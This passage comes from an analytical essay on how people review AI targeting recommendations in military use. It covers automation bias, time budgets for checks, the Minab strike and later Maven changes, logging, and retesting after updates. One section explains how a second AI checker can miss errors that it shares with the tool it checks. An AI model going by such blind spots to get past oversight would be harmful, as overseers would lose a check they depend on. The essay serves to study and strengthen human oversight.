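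Trust and reliance can diverge, so two officers may both rate their trust in the boat classifier at six out of seven on a questionnaire, while one follows a tenth of its wrong labels and the other follows half. An officer who never noticed the planted errors will also report high trust, because the tool appeared to make no mistakes.

Judging a tool by how much operators trust it can favour a worse tool. Suppose a new display raises operators' average trust rating from four to five out of seven, but also raises the rate at which they follow wrong advice from 30% to 45%. A programme that collected only trust questionnaires would adopt the display because it would have no record of the increase in errors.

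Questionnaires and interviews are still useful for explaining behaviour. A log can show that an officer never opened the second layer, but only the officer can say whether it was too slow, too confusing or seemed unnecessary. Asking operators about their views may also help identify under-reliance early. The War Zone mentions an earlier test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a pilot turned off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. A question before the flight might have revealed that belief.

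The most useful questions have answers that testers can check. Testers can ask officers how many in ten of the labels from B's classifier are wrong in haze, rather than how much they trust it, and compare the answer with the measured rate. An officer who says one when the true figure is four believes the classifier is more accurate in haze than it is, and testers can check the log to see whether that officer also skips B's images in bad weather.

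## Training, time limits and records in service

An officer who believes that B's classifier gets one label in ten wrong in haze can learn in a briefing that the true figure is four in ten. Training also affects whether the officer then opens B's image on a hazy day, but having time to look probably matters more.

### Practice with failures, accountability and a second reviewer

People seem to check a decision aid's advice more thoroughly when they have experienced its failures in training than when they have only been told about them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some were only told that the aid could fail, while others experienced its failures during training. Those who had experienced failures later checked significantly more of the readings needed to verify the aid's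 advice, though still not all of them. The experiment was too small to show how many wrong decisions such training prevents, and nobody seems to have measured this for a trained military crew.

Skitka and colleagues also tested training about automation bias in the study that found two-person crews no better than individuals. Trained participants followed fewer of the aid's wrong directives, but they missed just as many events that it failed to flag. Practice with the boat display should therefore include armed boats with no symbol as well as fishing boats with the wrong label.

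Accountability can reduce errors, depending on what people have to answer for. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors of both kinds when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for something else, such as speed, did not have this effect. The benefit isn't assured, since telling pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference in the earlier simulator study. It would probably disappear in a headquarters that judges analysts by the number of targets they process. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that Steven Feldstein, a former US official, says commanders use the current systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible.

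A second reviewer adds little if both people look at the same screen. Suppose a reviewer catches 20% of wrong recommendations when spending one minute on each. Two reviewers whose mistakes are independent would catch 36%, but two who share the same bias would catch barely more than 20%. If they divided the recommendations between them instead, one person could spend two minutes on each for the same total staff time. Where an error is serious enough to need two people, the second should see the image without the tool's label or the first reviewer's decision.

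General warnings are weak because they look the same whether the tool is right or wrong. Interrupting the decision seems to work better. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had some participants choose for themselves before seeing an AI's advice, wait for the advice, or ask for it. These participants followed wrong advice less often than those who immediately got the advice and an explanation, but they liked these designs less. The choices were about ingredients in meals, and participants faced no enemy or time limit.

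### One minute for each recommendation

Suppose a tool gives one reviewer 60 recommendations an hour, and a proper source check takes four minutes. For each check, the reviewer opens the record, looks at the image and compares it with something else. The reviewer can therefore fully check only 15 of the 60 recommendations.

Suppose also that six of the 60 are wrong, and that a full check catches 80% of errors, a one-minute look 20%, and a half-minute look 10%. These rates are invented to compare the choices.

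| Choice | How the hour is spent | Wrong recommendations approved | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer recommendations | 15 full checks | 0.3 | 45 leads wait or are lost |
| More reviewers | Four people make 60 full checks | 1.2 | Three more people on every shift |
| Checks sorted by risk | 8 full checks and 52 half-minute looks | 3.3 | Errors sorted as low-risk get a glance |
| Less review | 60 one-minute looks | 4.8 | Most errors pass |

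The third row assumes that sorting puts half of the errors among the eight full checks. If sorting did no better than chance, about 4.8 errors would pass, the same as with less review. The tool's own confidence scores are a poor basis for sorting, because the errors that matter most may have high scores. Reviewers at Minab were reportedly sure of the wrong label.

Real tempos can be close to this. In remarks carried by Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, claims that 50 to 100 people took six months to plan for about 1,000 targets in 2003, while in Iran one person planned for twice as many in two weeks. If that person worked 12 hours every day, each target got five minutes, compared with at least 50 hours of work in 2003. This is a vendor's claim about planning and doesn't include later reviewers, but it shows how little attention one target may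 now get at that stage.

Checking every target may take fewer additional reviewers than the tempo suggests. A four-minute check of each of 1,000 targets takes about 67 hours of work, which six people could finish in one 12-hour shift. Military reviewers normally look over planned targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to Albergotti, so there would have been time for such a check before the first day of the Iran campaign. But Central Command's civilian-harm team had been cut to one person, who would have needed more than five such shifts. The team's usual work, such as mapping the civilians around a target, takes much longer than four minutes. The Los Angeles Times reports that this review was routine but not mandatory, and that it is unclear whether it would have led to questions about the school.

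### Review under fire and the case for speed

Ukraine's Avengers system can flag up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera feeds, or about 71 an hour around the clock, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. People still validate the targets and decide which ones to strike with scarce munitions. The article raises the question of when this validation becomes validation in name only, with exhausted analysts approving recommendations they can no longer meaningfully evaluate.

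Checking each of the 12,000 for four minutes would take 800 hours a week, or 20 people working 40 hours each. A peacetime ministry could easily find 20 people, but The Cipher Brief describes front-line units at 50–60% of their authorised strength, and one brigade that reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week. The article makes a good case that review can become a formality under fire, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens, because it doesn't give the number of analysts who share the work or a measured rate at which they approve wrong targets.

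The same article makes a strong case for speed in air defence. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor can destroy an incoming drone without a person approving each shot. In a mass attack, waiting for approval could lead to more deaths, including civilian deaths, than letting the interceptor fire under preset rules. The article recommends reserving approval of each action for slow, high-stakes decisions. This seems right, and it means treating a planned strike on a building very differently from a drone seconds away.

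Harding (2026), in *AI at war in Iran*, quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, as saying that AI turns work that takes hours or days into seconds, so that leaders can decide faster than the enemy, and that a human always makes the final decision. Delay does carry risk. A boat at 30 knots travels 3.7 km during a four-minute source check, and if it is armed it may reach a ship. Cooper's assurance about the final decision is less helpful, because it doesn't cover what the person has time to examine.

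Feldstein doubts that speed wins wars and thinks leaders have confused the pace and scale of strikes with military victory. US forces had struck 13,000 targets in Iran by the end of the first month, but O'Connor found no conclusive outcome after nearly nine months. Too many other things affect a war for this to settle whether speed matters, but it weakens the claim that producing target lists more slowly would have been disastrous.

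Defense One (2026) concludes from Minab that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate it. Haste plausibly contributed, but staff had also reviewed the building over several years without correcting the entry, so extra time helps only if reviewers use it to look at something new.

### When to stop and check

A reviewer who cannot check everything needs rules about when to stop, preferably written before the shift starts. Five conditions each seem worth a rule.

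| Stop when | Boat example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| There is only one independent source | Only B's aircraft saw the boat | Ask for a look with a different sensor |
| The data are old for their purpose | The last observation was ten minutes ago | Find the boat again before acting on the label |
| Confidence falls outside the tested range | Testers measured B's classifier only in clear weather, and there is haze | Treat the label as unconfirmed |
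| An error would cost a great deal | The proposal is to fire, not to look closer | Have a second person judge the image without the label |
| The output has no record | C's report arrives without an origin | Ask C by radio, and don't count the report until C answers |

How soon data counts as old has to depend on the claim. A boat's position is doubtful after a minute, while a building's use may not change for years. The Minab entry would probably have met the conditions for old data, a single source and serious harm from an error, as long as the record showed the age of the images and the common source behind the approvals.

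The rules also have to fit the time available. If each of the five rules applies to 5% of recommendations, independently of the others, at least one applies to about 23%, or 14 of the 60 each hour. At four minutes for each of those and half a minute for each of the rest, reviewing an hour's recommendations takes 79 minutes. The unit then has to raise a threshold, add a reviewer or slow the tool down. On the first day of a large campaign, nearly every recommendation is to fire, so the rule about costly errors would stop nearly all of them unless it also ranks targets by the number of people who may be nearby.

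Commanders should also decide what happens when the reviewer runs out of time. An unchecked recommendation for a planned strike should wait, but waiting may be the worst option when a missile is approaching a ship, so the two cases need different defaults. The Cipher Brief proposes that each type of mission have a short written statement of where people are involved and what the force gives up in return. Such a statement would also make it harder to blame an operator for skipping a check they had no time to make.

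In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should trigger suspension of the whole system in comparable missions, an independent review and a public explanation. He borrows the idea from software companies that stop new releases when a service exceeds its "error budget", an agreed level of failure. The objection is that suspending a tool in wartime sends staff back to manual methods, which have their own errors, and that at Minab the wrong entry was in a database those methods also use. A narrower version could suspend only the function in doubt.

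An error budget can also prompt action before anyone is hurt. Suppose B promises that 90% of its labels are right, and patrols later inspect 40 of the labelled boats. Four wrong labels would be normal, but eight or more would occur only about 4% of the time if the promise were true. If patrols find that many, B should withdraw the classifier until it knows why.

### What changed after Minab

In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that Central Command had tightened its targeting procedures after the strike. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* summarises the report. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian or military. The military also added open-source data about civilian activity and strengthened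 the procedure for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

Automatic reassessment addresses a weakness in the older practice that Albergotti describes. Reviewers who noticed an anomaly could send the target for a detailed comparison of satellite images, but reviewers with outdated information had little reason to suspect a problem. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the new functions had already caught some anomalies. Nobody has published how many they caught, how many flags were false, or how many wrong entries they missed.

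Maven still can't correct outdated information in the military's authoritative databases, according to The Yeshiva World. A planner may remove a flagged building from one list while the incorrect entry remains in the database for the next planner. Similarly, the 2019 note about the school never reached the relevant database.

Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that bad intelligence could cause another such strike. 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране* reports private warnings that the chance of a repeat remains high. The site got this account through the Russian state agency RIA Novosti, so the stronger wording deserves some caution. The worry is still reasonable, because some staff wrongly expected Maven to flag stale data before the strike. Now that it does so at least some of the time, they have more reason to treat a target without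 a flag as cleared.

### Whether AI can check AI

A second AI system adds independent evidence only if it examines something the first did not, or fails for different reasons. Suppose a tool is wrong in 10% of cases and the checker misses 20% of errors. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the cause of the error, 2% of cases will have an uncaught error. But if half of the tool's errors come from a database that the checker also relies on, the checker will miss all of those and 20% of the rest, leaving uncaught errors in 6% of cases.

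Provenance records can show whether a check on a recommendation used new evidence. If the recommendation and the check both trace back to the same database entry, the check has tested only whether the system is consistent. A check against a current image or a business listing brings in new evidence. The Decoder mentions an automated comparison with public services such as Google Maps, which could flag a building for a person to examine. The comparison might miss a clinic that opened last month, and an enemy could edit public listings to protect a real military site.

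In the boat example, a second classifier that examines B's image might correct an error caused by the first one's training, but it works from the same hazy image. Two language models given the same reports may also be more alike than expected, even if they come from different makers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. The more accurate models also had highly correlated errors. A programme should therefore measure how often the checker misses the tool's actual errors, instead of multiplying two separate accuracy figures.

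### What the log must contain

Provenance shows where the tool's information came from. An inquiry must also establish what reached the operator, who may honestly misremember it. For each decision, the log needs at least the following:

- The screen as it was at that moment, including the percentage, the number of sources and their ages.
- What the operator opened, and for how long.
- The versions of the classifier, fusion software and display, with the settings in force, such as the 20% starting figure.
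- The recommendation, any alternatives, and anything the tool withheld.
- The operator's choice, the reason if there was time to give one, and the voice traffic around it.
- The difference between each system's clock and a common time.

The *Vincennes* inquiry shows why recording voice traffic matters. The cruiser's data tapes showed that an operator selected track 4474 for five seconds, but such data can't establish what the captain asked or heard. Clock differences also matter because an error of 20 seconds could reverse the recorded order of two reports. A log showing that the operator opened a panel doesn't prove that anyone read the panel.

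Storage is not much of an obstacle to keeping records. Saving three half-megabyte screen images for each recommendation, at 60 recommendations an hour, takes about two gigabytes a day. Whether the records are kept depends more on priorities. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon scrapped a records database while cutting the staff who work to protect civilians.

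A unit can test its log before it is needed by having someone who was not on shift pick an ordinary decision from the previous month and rebuild the screen from the log alone. If the rebuilt screen shows 94% and the officer saw 80%, the log is missing the correction that removed C's copy.

### Who holds the log in a coalition

No single nation holds all the records on the boat. B holds the image and the classifier's settings, C holds the record of the relay, and A holds the record of the officer's screen. Each nation will probably want to keep its own log, for secrecy and because its courts may ask for it. An inquiry can combine the three logs only if all three nations kept the observation's identifier and still have their records.

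A single log at an alliance headquarters would be easier to search, but B would have to hand over details that it masks in its reports, and the headquarters would be a tempting target for spies. It seems more practical to leave the logs with their owners and agree on two duties in advance. First, if any member names an identifier after an incident, the others have, say, 24 hours to stop deleting records connected to it. Second, each nation must regularly deposit a digital fingerprint of its log, a short code calculated from the contents, with a neutral office. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the contents, but it will no longer match the log if someone changes it later.

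These duties would not force B to show its records to A. The allies therefore need to decide before the operation who may read those records after a death, and whether an investigator from a third nation could read them on everyone's behalf.

### When an update requires new tests and training

Operators can perform worse after an update even if it makes their tool more accurate. Suppose version 4.2 of B's classifier labels 900 of 1,000 boats correctly and version 4.3 labels 920 of them correctly. The new version may have fixed 60 old errors and introduced 40 new ones on boats that operators had learned to leave unchecked. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) describe this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* and report that ordinary training methods do not produce updates compatible with users' earlier experience. They measure compatibility by the share of the old version's correct answers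 that the new version also gets right, which in this example is 860 out of 900, or 96%.

The amount of testing can depend on what changed.

| Change | New tests | New training |
|---|---|---|
| Wording or layout of the display | Whether operators can still count the sources in 10 seconds | A short drill |
| Classifier, or the data behind it | Calibration in each condition, compatibility, and a trial with planted errors | Practice on the new version's errors |
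| Fusion rules or starting figures | Known cases, including C's copy | A briefing, with practice if the percentages shift noticeably |
| A different language model | Supported sentences, and whether numbers survive the summary | Practice on its typical errors |
| A new data source | Whether it repeats an existing one | A briefing on its age and gaps |

Hudson cites a Reuters report that Palantir faced the task of removing Anthropic's technology from Maven. A replacement language model could score as well on general tests but make different mistakes with intelligence reports, so operators' experience of the old model would be a poor guide to the new one. Hudson also notes that the Red Cross has recommended retesting or suspending military AI when doubts arise about its reliability, safety or legality. A programme that knows its software has changed should do so without waiting for doubts to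 arise.

Full trials take weeks, and some fixes can't wait that long. The dozens of changes to Maven came during a war, and it is unclear from public accounts whether anyone tested them with operators. A reasonable compromise is to install an urgent fix after checking it on known cases, keep the old version ready, and show the operator that the software is new. Until a trial with operators is complete, the unit can fully check the sources behind every high-stakes recommendation from the new version and accept the slower pace.
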